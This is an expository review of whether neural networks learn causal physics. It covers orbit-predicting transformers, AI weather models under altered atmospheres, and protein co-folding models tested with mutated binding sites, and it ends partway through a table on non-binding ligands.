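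The network must recover the planet's position, since it predicts the next one so accurately, but it may do so in a form that a linear probe misses. Linear probes similarly missed the colours of Othello discs until researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. The poor linear map is still a plausible reason why the network had difficulty learning the force from a few examples.

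In smaller experiments on simple waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the map's unexplained variation by about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by a little more than half.

Liu and colleagues then gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. With ordinary numbers, each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this problem, because the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every data set size tested.

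Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely until the researchers limited its *context*, the number of past positions it can use. They compared networks with a context of 100 positions and networks with a context of 2, using linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from their internal activity.

| Quantity | R² with a context of 100 | R² with a context of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
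| Force on the planet | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A short context has this effect because the two latest positions supply everything in Newton's formula except the acceleration. A network that has only those positions therefore needs to calculate the acceleration, or something equivalent. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead. The change between these two lengths was gradual.

The long context also gave more accurate predictions. If each observed position is off by about 0.01 in a random direction, extrapolating in a straight line from two positions gives an error of about 0.022, before the network adds the effect of gravity. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method on these data.

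Liu and colleagues call the two networks Keplerian and Newtonian, but their evidence for these names comes only from probes. They did not edit the short-context network's representation of the force to see whether the planet's predicted path would change accordingly. An R² of 0.9 also means that each network contains a good deal of information about the other's quantities. The experiment does establish that the context length changes which quantities the network represents precisely.

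The researchers present the limit of two positions as a general preference for local explanations. The limit is also a substantial hint, because someone has to know that two positions are enough. Other projects have given their networks more of the answer. In 2023, for example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into it.

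Results also depend on the type of network. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, while a transformer can look back at the whole sequence. Vafa and colleagues tested both on an object that moves left and right among five positions on a line. They measured whether each network treated different routes to the same position alike, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 while a transformer scored 0.48. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) trained networks to predict physical motion, then cut the available history from 20 frames to 4. Representations trained with a recurrent network kept their accuracy much better than those trained with a transformer, and the gap was larger for forecasts further ahead.

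Liu doubts that a world model has to be Newtonian. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the research, Liu observes that people can predict where a ball will land without any physics, probably by continuing its curve. This is a fair point about prediction, but a person who only continues the curve would be wrong about where the ball would land on the moon.

### Doubling the star's mass

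Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would handle situations far outside its training data, while one that fits curves would not, but they did not test this. A simple intervention shows that representing the force is not enough.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle with *r* = 1 around a star with *GM* = 1. Its speed is 1, and it takes 2π, or about 6.28, units of time to go round. Now the star's mass suddenly doubles, so that *GM* = 2. The planet's position and speed are the same at that instant, but the pull on it is twice as strong. Its energy, per unit of mass, becomes

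*v*²/2 − *GM*/*r* = 1/2 − 2 = −3/2

and the rest follows from standard formulas for orbits:

- The semi-major axis is *GM*/(2 × 3/2) = 2/3.
- The planet is now moving too slowly to stay in a circle, so it starts to fall inwards from the farthest point of its new orbit. The distance to that point is *a*(1 + *e*) = 1, which gives *e* = 0.5.
- The period is 2π√(*a*³/*GM*) = 2π√(4/27), or about 2.42.

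After 1.21 units of time, the planet is on the other side of the star, at a distance of only 1/3. A network that continues the original circular orbit will predict that the planet is still at a distance of 1 and has covered less than a fifth of the circle. The prediction is off by 1.16, more than the radius of the original orbit.

A network that calculates the force can make the same mistake. *GM* was 1 in all of Liu and colleagues' data, so a network could learn that the acceleration is 1/*r*² without treating the mass as a variable. It would then calculate an acceleration of 1 instead of 2 and predict that the planet stays on the circle. To predict the new orbit, the network needs to represent the mass as a separate variable that it can change.

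A network could get the new mass in two ways. The first is for someone to supply it. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) does something similar with simple equations, giving the transformer the equation's parameter as part of its input. The paper also checks that the networks use the parameter. In one network, blocking the second layer's access to it increased the mismatch with the true behaviour from 0.03 to 0.61, while blocking the first layer's access made little difference. But neither orbit network had an input for the mass.

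The second way is to work out the new mass from how the planet moves after the change. This takes at least three positions, because two give only the planet's position and velocity, while a third gives its acceleration, and *GM* is the acceleration times *r*². A network that sees only two positions, the context that gave the best representation of force, therefore cannot detect that the mass has doubled. For the same reason, a two-position context would not be a good remedy for the original network of Vafa and colleagues, whose stars differed in mass by up to a factor of ten.

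A context of 100 positions contains the necessary information, but it also contains positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues recorded a position every 0.2 units of time, so the last old position would drop out of the context only after 20 units, when the planet had gone round its new orbit eight times. Until then, a network that fitted a single ellipse to the whole context would mix positions from two orbits.

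*History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design that avoids this choice between a long context and a force rule. One part of the network estimates the velocity and properties of the particular system, such as its mass, from past positions. Another part uses those estimates in equations of motion to calculate what happens next.

### Experiments that change the system

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) report the experiments most similar to the doubled-star case. They trained transformers on 100,000 systems with one planet each, then gave the models 32 positions from a new system and had them predict the rest.

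Some tests used larger or smaller masses. For a network that predicts the planet's movement relative to its star, the average squared error rose from 0.26 to 0.44 square AU with larger masses and fell to 0.10 with smaller ones. This effect is fairly mild, but the masses were different from the start of the orbit and stayed constant, so the 32 observed positions already showed how fast the planet moved around the heavier star. The network could adjust to the new mass without being able to predict the effect of changing it.

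Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to predict forces around a star like the sun, then doubled the star's mass without retraining them. The predicted forces then pointed in roughly the right direction slightly less often. But doubling the mass doesn't change the direction of the force at a given position, so this test can't show whether the network accounts for the mass.

In a more revealing intervention, the researchers added a second planet that exerted no force on the first. The first planet's orbit stayed the same, so the predictions for it should not have changed. The table gives the average squared error of those predictions in square AU.

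| Prediction method | One planet | Second planet added |
|---|---|---|
| Network using positions relative to the star | 0.66 | 5.04 |
| The same network with extra training on changes over time | 0.35 | 5.06 |
| Network with a built-in calculation for pairs of bodies | 0.62 | 12,795 |
| Assuming that the planet does not move | 5.08 | 5.08 |

Adding an extra planet made all three networks useless, including the third, which had been among the most accurate on ordinary orbits. The failure is understandable because the networks had been trained on only one planet at a time, but a causal model would have ignored the extra planet. Running the network separately on each pair of star and planet could prevent the failure, but the researchers would then be supplying the fact that the planets do not affect each other.

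Their pendulum experiments come closer to the problem of a built-in mass. They trained a network to learn a pendulum's equation of motion from images and simulated measurements. On ordinary pendulums, its average error in the angle was 0.22 radians. When they made gravity 1.5 times as strong, the error rose to 0.91, slightly worse than a network with no equation (0.87). In another experiment, they varied the strength of gravity relative to the pendulum's length and fitted one number in the learned equation to 32 observed moments. With exact observations, this cut the error from 0.72 to 0.001. With observations estimated from images, the error fell only from 0.75 to 0.62. A learned equation can therefore give accurate predictions after a force changes if the right number is free to vary and the observations are precise enough to determine it.

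The same study found that accuracy and good physics do not always improve together. Training one orbit network to predict how its internal activity would change over time reduced the variation in the planet's angular momentum, which should stay constant, but more than doubled the error in the planet's position. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that weather models departed from the atmosphere's real dynamics in ways that ordinary forecast errors do not reveal.

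Video models fail in both ways these orbit examples illustrate. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine models that generate a video from a still image. It changed something physical in the scene and compared the new video with the correct outcome. Some videos hardly changed when they should have, like a prediction that doesn't account for the doubled star. Others changed motion that should have stayed the same, as the orbit networks did when the second planet appeared. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best models scored only about 0.25 to 0.30 for preserving unaffected motion.

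One direct way to score such tests is to compare the difference between two forecasts with the true difference. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) does this by having a forecasting network continue two histories that are identical except for the effects of one parameter. For orbits, the histories could come from stars with *GM* = 1 and *GM* = 2. This would test whether a network responds correctly to mass when the mass can be inferred from the history. Testing whether it can predict the result of a sudden doubling would require histories that are identical up to the change, and some other way to give the network the new mass.

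### Language models and unfamiliar forces

Unlike a network trained only on orbits, a general language model is trained on a great deal of text about Newton's laws. For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave three such models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 planetary positions and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for its strength at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

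In principle, one known value is enough. In their published example, the outcome is about 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 AU from the sun. At the last position, 25.6 AU from the sun, the inverse-square law gives

2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' answers were nevertheless poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law of gravity from them. The formulas it produced were simpler than those from the orbit network, though the experiment was also much smaller. The experiment tested whether the models would recognise that the law was relevant without being told, and a model that can answer textbook questions about gravity could still fail.

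*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in 22 simulated worlds where knowing the textbook laws is less useful because the physics is unfamiliar. Examples include gravity that weakens at an unusual rate, forces that reverse over time, and invisible particles. Unlike the orbit networks, a language model in this test can run interventions. It can place particles anywhere, choose their speeds and charges, and observe what happens. At the end it must explain the world's physics in words and write a program that predicts the motion of new particles.

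To pass, a model needed both an accurate program and a good explanation. The strongest of the eleven models passed in about half of the worlds, and they consistently failed when something hidden, such as an invisible type of particle, affected the motion. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying idea. A model can add adjustable numbers to its program until the program matches the observed paths, but a program that leaves out an invisible particle cannot predict what would happen if that particle moved.

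## AI weather models given altered atmospheres

A person can work out by hand how an intervention should change the orbit of a single planet. The atmosphere is far more complicated, and nobody can heat the tropics for three weeks to see how the weather over North America would change. Meteorologists can still predict roughly what should happen, using physics-based models that apply the theory of how air moves.

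A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air in each one. To simulate an intervention, a researcher changes a number and runs the model again. The results are imperfect because clouds and other things smaller than a box enter only through approximate formulas, but the equations also apply to weather that nobody has recorded.

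### Learning from forty years of weather

AI weather models learn from a *reanalysis* instead of solving these equations. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. Most AI weather models train on about 40 years of ERA5, the reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each training example is a pair of atmospheric states a fixed time apart, and the network learns to compute the later state from the earlier one. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input, so a network with a 24-hour step makes a ten-day forecast in ten steps.

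AI weather models are now very accurate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, notes that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But most of those measures average over ordinary days, which resemble days in the training data. A network could score well on them by learning how air moves or by learning which weather patterns usually follow others.

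### Disturbing a steady atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried to tell these apart with Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks trained separately to take steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. They first needed a calm background. They averaged many years of winter or late-summer weather, ran the model for one step to see how much this average changed, and then subtracted that change at every step:

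next state = model's output − change from the average state + any steady heating

Without a disturbance, this atmosphere stays the same forever, so any change results from what the researchers add. It is also smoother than the atmosphere on any real day the model trained on. In real air, effects travel outwards at limited speeds, but the researchers expected a local disturbance in the model to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

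In one experiment, researchers warmed the air in an AI weather model over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. Theory predicts winds converging along the equator, a rotating circulation on each side of it, and a chain of waves reaching towards the poles. The model's forecast included all of these, and the waves grew gradually over 20 days. They were larger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter and the winds guide such waves better.

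Another experiment placed a trough of low pressure, several kilometres up, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. A surface storm should form east of such a trough, and the disturbance should spread downstream faster than the trough moves. The model produced both effects, along with small secondary storms of a kind common there in winter. Under summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and the small ones did not appear.

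To test how the model's wind responds to pressure, Hakim and Masanam lowered the pressure in one place at a single level and changed nothing else, so the new low had no winds around it. Air should rush towards the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. After one hour the model's wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second, after three hours it had doubled in speed and begun to turn, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours. That timing is about right, since the Earth's rotation takes some nine hours to turn a swinging pendulum by 90 degrees at that latitude. The model's wind turned more slowly near the equator, where the rotation turns wind much less.

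The last experiment tested whether weak lows in the tropical Atlantic would grow into hurricanes. Lows less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep did not develop, while deeper ones intensified quickly and, as theory predicts, took a more northerly track. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a low that had previously become a hurricane died away, as it should, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour.

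Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics in these cases. They compared its behaviour with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model running the same experiments, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. The dry hurricane experiment is the weaker evidence, because dry air goes with weak storms in the training data too, and a network that had learned only this correlation would also predict that the hurricane dies. The pressure experiment is harder to explain by correlation. Outside the tropics, real lows almost always have winds circling them, so the network had to predict what would follow from a low without those winds, which would be very rare in the training data.

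Other models may not do as well. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) ran four AI models for 60 days and, partway through, replaced one variable, such as temperature or wind, with its true values. In the real atmosphere the variables constrain one another, so correcting one should improve the rest. Two general-purpose models spread the correction to the other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. But the four models behaved very differently.

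### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were unusual but not extreme. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from weaker storms how very strong ones behave. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To make strong storms gray swans for the model FourCastNet, the researchers removed from its training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

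Removing the strong storms took out a quarter of the training data, so the researchers also trained a version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of that version's 255 forecasts reached Category 5 strength, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. When the forecasts started from storms stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that they would weaken towards strengths found in that data.

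This version scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so no one could have told from these scores alone that it would miss the most dangerous storms.

The model could apply what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed these cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still predicted Category 5 strength for many storms in that ocean. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as a model trained on the full data. However, it learned nothing useful from the deep winter storms outside the tropics, which were still in its training data and had equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour.

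FourCastNet therefore seems to have learned how storms of a given kind and strength develop, wherever they occur, but not how storms stronger than those in its training data develop. In Woodward's terms, the relation it learned holds over a limited range. Its failure on the strongest storms does not prove that it learned no mechanism for weaker ones, since data on weaker storms may not be enough to determine how the strongest behave.

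A separate check of the physics also went badly. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

inward push = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, and *f* depends on latitude. At 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second needs a push of 0.0525 metres per second squared. Doubling the wind raises this to 0.205, nearly four times as much. A model that had learned this rule from moderate storms could apply it to stronger ones. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. This was also true of the fully trained version, which forecast strong cyclones far better but was no more consistent with the physics.

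Tests of later models show a pattern similar to FourCastNet's. Messori and colleagues describe a study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) of heat, cold and wind records broken in 2018 and 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based model over all forecasts combined, but lost to it on the record-breaking events at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors were larger the further an event exceeded the old record.

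Weather that breaks only a local record can be easier to predict. GraphCast and an ECMWF AI model predicted Dubai's extreme rainfall of April 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Similar storms had occurred elsewhere, so this case closely resembles the transfer between oceans.

Even in unusual weather, a learned regularity can give better forecasts than physics-based models. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. The researchers suspect that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts usually move.

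Newer AI models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, FGN, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based equivalent for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, but once the researchers allowed for such biases, its wind and central pressure varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses of the storms. FGN's training scored each variable and place separately, so it did not directly reward getting this relationship right. However, the training data for these models included strong cyclones, so their success does not show that they could predict the strongest storms after training only on weaker ones.

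### Running the weather backwards

Tiny changes to the atmosphere reveal as much about a model as extreme ones do. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors in a forecast's starting data grow fastest, because they disturb small, quick motions such as individual clouds, which then disturb larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore gains less time than the last, and forecasts reach a limit that better measurements can't extend. This is the *butterfly effect*. It goes beyond ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. If every error doubled every two days, for example, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would add about ten doublings, or 20 days, of useful forecasts.

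Researchers test for the butterfly effect by running a model many times from almost identical starting states and measuring how quickly the results diverge. Selz and Craig, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that an AI model completely failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny differences. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same failure in several more AI models. The AI models behaved much like physics-based ones when the starting differences were larger. When the differences were tiny, they grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based runs but kept growing at their usual slow rate in the AI runs.

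Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past, which should be practically impossible. The atmosphere is *dissipative*, meaning that friction and mixing smooth out differences. Suppose a metal bar has alternating warm and cool stretches, and the contrast between them shrinks to a tenth every hour. Running the equations backwards multiplies both the contrast and any error by ten every hour, so an error of one millionth grows to 1 in six hours. If the stretches are half as long, they fade four times as fast and the error takes only an hour and a half to grow that much, so errors in the finest details ruin the calculation almost at once.

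The backward network had the same design and training data (ERA5) as the forward network, but with the inputs and outputs swapped. Predictions counted as skilful while their departures from normal pressure patterns about five kilometres up had a correlation above 0.6 with the real departures. The forward network's predictions stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the backward network's for 6.5 days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks behave this way because they learn a smoother version of the atmosphere, since their training data leave out most small, fast processes. Partly because of experiments like Hakim and Masanam's, they do not conclude that the networks learn weather as a sequence that can run backwards as easily as forwards, though the behaviour might suggest it.

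### Why a less physical model can forecast better

To test this explanation, they used a simple set of equations called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motions. Because the equations are known, a network can learn from complete data. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, behaved like AI weather models in that they forecast well, could predict the past, and lacked the butterfly effect. When networks of the same design saw every variable at every time step, they behaved like the real system, with small errors growing rapidly and backward predictions blowing up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

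Pangu-Weather's four networks allowed a similar comparison on real weather. Small differences grew slowly with 24-hour steps, and forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, the differences grew much as they do in physics-based models, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

On this account, the 24-hour network learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions themselves. Errors in the small motions therefore can't grow and spoil the forecast, as they can in a physics-based model that simulates those motions in detail.

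Part of the lost skill may come simply from the number of steps, since the 1-hour network takes 24 to cover a day and each adds its own error. The number of steps is unlikely to explain the rapid growth of small differences, because Lorenz 96 networks that took equally short steps but were given only the slow variables mostly did not show it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call the growth in Pangu-Weather the real butterfly effect, because ERA5 is coarse even at hourly steps and some of the growth near the poles comes from the model becoming unstable.

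Even with these doubts, the comparison weakens the case that accurate forecasts show a network has learned physics. The Pangu-Weather network that forecasts best is also the one whose errors grow least realistically. Similarly, the orbit networks with a longer context predicted better but represented the force less precisely. Fang and Mengaldo (2025) also found, in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, that the network with the lowest error did not always best preserve a system's dynamics. The weather forecasts they examined made the atmosphere look less complex than it is.

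A coarse model can still capture cause and effect at its own scale. Someone may know that opening a valve fills a tank without following the swirls of water. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network seems to be similar, since it responds sensibly to a large trough or a patch of heating but not to a tiny perturbation. That limitation is worth accepting in a forecast of next week's weather.

The problem may be worse for climate, where researchers usually want to know how the atmosphere responds to a steady push over many years. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, notes that networks built to imitate the climate often fail to reproduce such responses, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to missing variables as a possible reason. Pangu-Weather's response to tropical heating is encouraging, but it covers only 20 days.

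### Scoring the physics of a forecast

Researchers can also check physical relationships in ordinary forecasts, without altering the atmosphere. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, did this for 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rains and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. From each forecast they computed quantities that combine several variables, such as how fast winds bring moisture into a region, and compared them with the same quantities in ERA5. They used 25 such measures and turned each error into a score:

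score = 100 × e^(−(error/scale)²)

A perfect match scores 100, and an error as large as the chosen scale scores 37.

More accurate models usually agreed better with physics, but not always. For tropical storm Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. In one heatwave, Aurora's errors were about 26% larger than a rival's, but its physics score was 59 to the rival's 46. The best model also varied by process. In cyclones, Aurora best matched the winds around the centre, while GraphCast best matched the warmth of the core.

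GFS, the US weather service's physics-based model, had the lowest overall score, 27, while the six AI models scored between 36 and 46. Part of the gap comes from using ERA5 as the reference, because the AI models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. When Wang and colleagues compared GFS with its own analyses instead, its score rose to 30. But GFS solves the equations of motion at every step, so its low score can't mean that it contains less physics than the networks do. A forecast that obeys those equations still loses points if it puts a front in the wrong place. The benchmark measures how closely a forecast matches the structure of the weather that occurred. A network can score well on it without being able to predict how that weather would have changed if the sea had been warmer.

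## Protein structure models given mutated binding sites

Proteins are much easier to intervene on than the atmosphere. A researcher can change a few letters of a protein's sequence in a model's input, and a laboratory can make the altered protein and measure how it behaves. In the best-known test of AI protein models, however, the researchers changed the sequences without making the proteins, so nobody knows the right answers for certain.

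### What holds a molecule in a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Each amino acid in the chain, or *residue*, has the same backbone and one of 20 side chains. Glycine's side chain is a single hydrogen atom, phenylalanine's is a bulky, oily ring, and some others carry an electric charge. Many proteins have a *binding site*, a pocket that fits a particular small molecule, called a *ligand*. Many drugs work by taking the place of a protein's natural ligand.

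Several weak forces keep a ligand in its pocket. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen atoms on one molecule form weak bonds with oxygen or nitrogen atoms on the other, and oily surfaces cling together in water. The shapes also have to fit, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space. ATP, which supplies energy for reactions in the cell, has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, which positively charged side chains hold in place.

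Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and similar *co-folding models* predict a protein's shape and its ligand's position together, using the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. They start with the atoms in random positions and adjust them step by step into a structure. Developers train these models on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. A predicted position, or *pose*, usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms (Å) of where the experiment found them, a distance slightly longer than a chemical bond.

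AlphaFold 3 placed ligands correctly about 81% of the time on a common benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. A model could reach this accuracy by learning the forces that hold a ligand in place, or by learning where particular kinds of ligand usually sit in particular kinds of protein. A model that had learned only the usual locations would still put the ligand there after mutations removed everything that held it.

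### Emptying and filling the pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried this on four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They began with ATP and CDK2, a human protein that helps to control cell division. They found the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and changed all of them at once, in three ways:

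- To glycine, which removes the side chains' contacts with ATP and leaves a hole.
- To phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings.
- To dissimilar residues, so that a small side chain that mixes well with water gives way to a large, oily one, and the reverse.

With the binding site unchanged, all four models placed ATP close to its true position, with errors from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. When the binding-site residues were changed to glycine, the models still put ATP in much the same place, although the charged side chains that had held its tail were gone. With phenylalanine, some predictions shifted, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and in several predictions atoms overlapped. With dissimilar residues, the models again kept ATP in the original pocket. However, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked ATP's flat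 ring system against a newly added tryptophan, as real molecules often do.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. As a control, Masters and colleagues used a structure from outside the training data, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor in its ATP pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even in the unaltered protein. The other three models placed it correctly and barely moved it after any of the mutations. The models cannot have memorised this exact pairing of protein and inhibitor, but they may have relied on similar ones, because many proteins related to MEK1 have an ATP pocket in the same place.

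The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever change they made to the pocket, more than half of the correctly predicted poses stayed where they were. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% had the correct pose before the changes and 42% to 52% still had it afterwards. If these percentages refer to the same complexes, the changes moved between a third and almost half of the correct poses. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the pocket's contents, but much less often than one would expect after such drastic changes.

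Part of the reason may be that most co-folding models also receive an alignment, a list of similar sequences from related proteins. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 residues hardly affects which relatives a search finds, so much of the input stays the same. But alignments can't be the whole explanation, because Chai-1 did not use them and still left ATP in place. Mutations also have surprisingly little effect on the overall shape AlphaFold 3 predicts for a protein. On average, up to 40% of residues can change before that shape becomes meaningfully different, according to *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026).

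### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while leaving the protein unchanged. Glucose forms hydrogen bonds with its pocket in the protein glucose dehydrogenase. They blocked these bonds one at a time by adding methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen that also take up space. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first methyl group. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, while Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site even after the last methyl group.

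Another experiment replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. One group made little difference in any model. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket but left its ring end in place. The other two models hardly moved it.

### Whether the ligands would really have left

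Masters and colleagues had no laboratory measurements of the altered complexes. For some of these complexes, they used a physics-based simulation to estimate how likely the ligand was to be in its pocket.

| Complex | Probability that the ligand is bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unchanged | 61% |
| Pocket residues changed to glycine | 42% |
| Pocket residues changed to phenylalanine | 0% |
| Pocket residues changed to dissimilar ones | 0% |
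| ATP with one, two or three positive groups | 0% |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose, unchanged | 91% |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 6% |
| Glucose with three methyl groups | 0% |

These results make the glycine test much weaker evidence against the models than it first seems. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in the emptied pocket, and nothing blocks its way in, so a prediction that leaves it there may be roughly right. The phenylalanine test is stronger evidence because the mutated pocket has no room for ATP. Predictions with overlapping atoms are also wrong regardless of where the ligand binds.

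Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's immediate response to the first methyl group in the glucose tests as expected. In the simulation, however, glucose usually stays bound at that point, so a model can respond to an intervention and still be wrong about its effect.

Simulations also have errors, and simpler physics-based methods gave different results from this one. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a quick energy calculation predicted that ATP would bind more tightly in the pocket full of phenylalanine than in the original. A docking program, which tries a ligand in many positions and scores each with approximate physics, also put ATP back near its original place. Both methods started from structures that a co-folding model had already built with ATP in the pocket, which may have helped ATP fit, but the results still show that a program can contain physical rules and fail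 this test.

### Ligands that do not bind

One reviewer objected that developers built these models for proteins and ligands already known to bind. Every ligand in the training structures is bound, and the models always output a set of positions, so they have no direct way to indicate that a ligand does not bind. In effect, they estimate where a ligand would sit *if* it bound. The original site might be a reasonable estimate even after mutations have destroyed the pocket.

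A similar gap appears in protein folding. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined the full range of structures that the newer model Boltz-2 generates for chignolin, a tiny protein that folds and unfolds. Boltz-2 has learned the folded shape well, but not how easily the protein unfolds. It gives chignolin only a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state, while experiments find it unfolded about 45% of the time.

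A model's output could still reflect uncertainty by placing the ligand elsewhere on the protein or by having a lower confidence score. Another reviewer pointed out that confidence fell from above 90 to below 90 when Masters and colleagues altered the complexes in their case studies, and argued that such predictions should not count against the models. Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unaltered complexes scored above 90, although AlphaFold 3 predicted about 80% of the 285 correctly. They also found that the share of ligand poses that did not move was similar at all levels of confidence.

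Tests on real molecules that do not bind provide clearer evidence. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) checked whether various scores could pick out the molecules that bind from among those that laboratories had already tested against three proteins. The table shows how often a molecule that binds scored higher than one that does not, so guessing would give 50%.

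| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 56% | 84% | 79% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46% | 71% | 71% |

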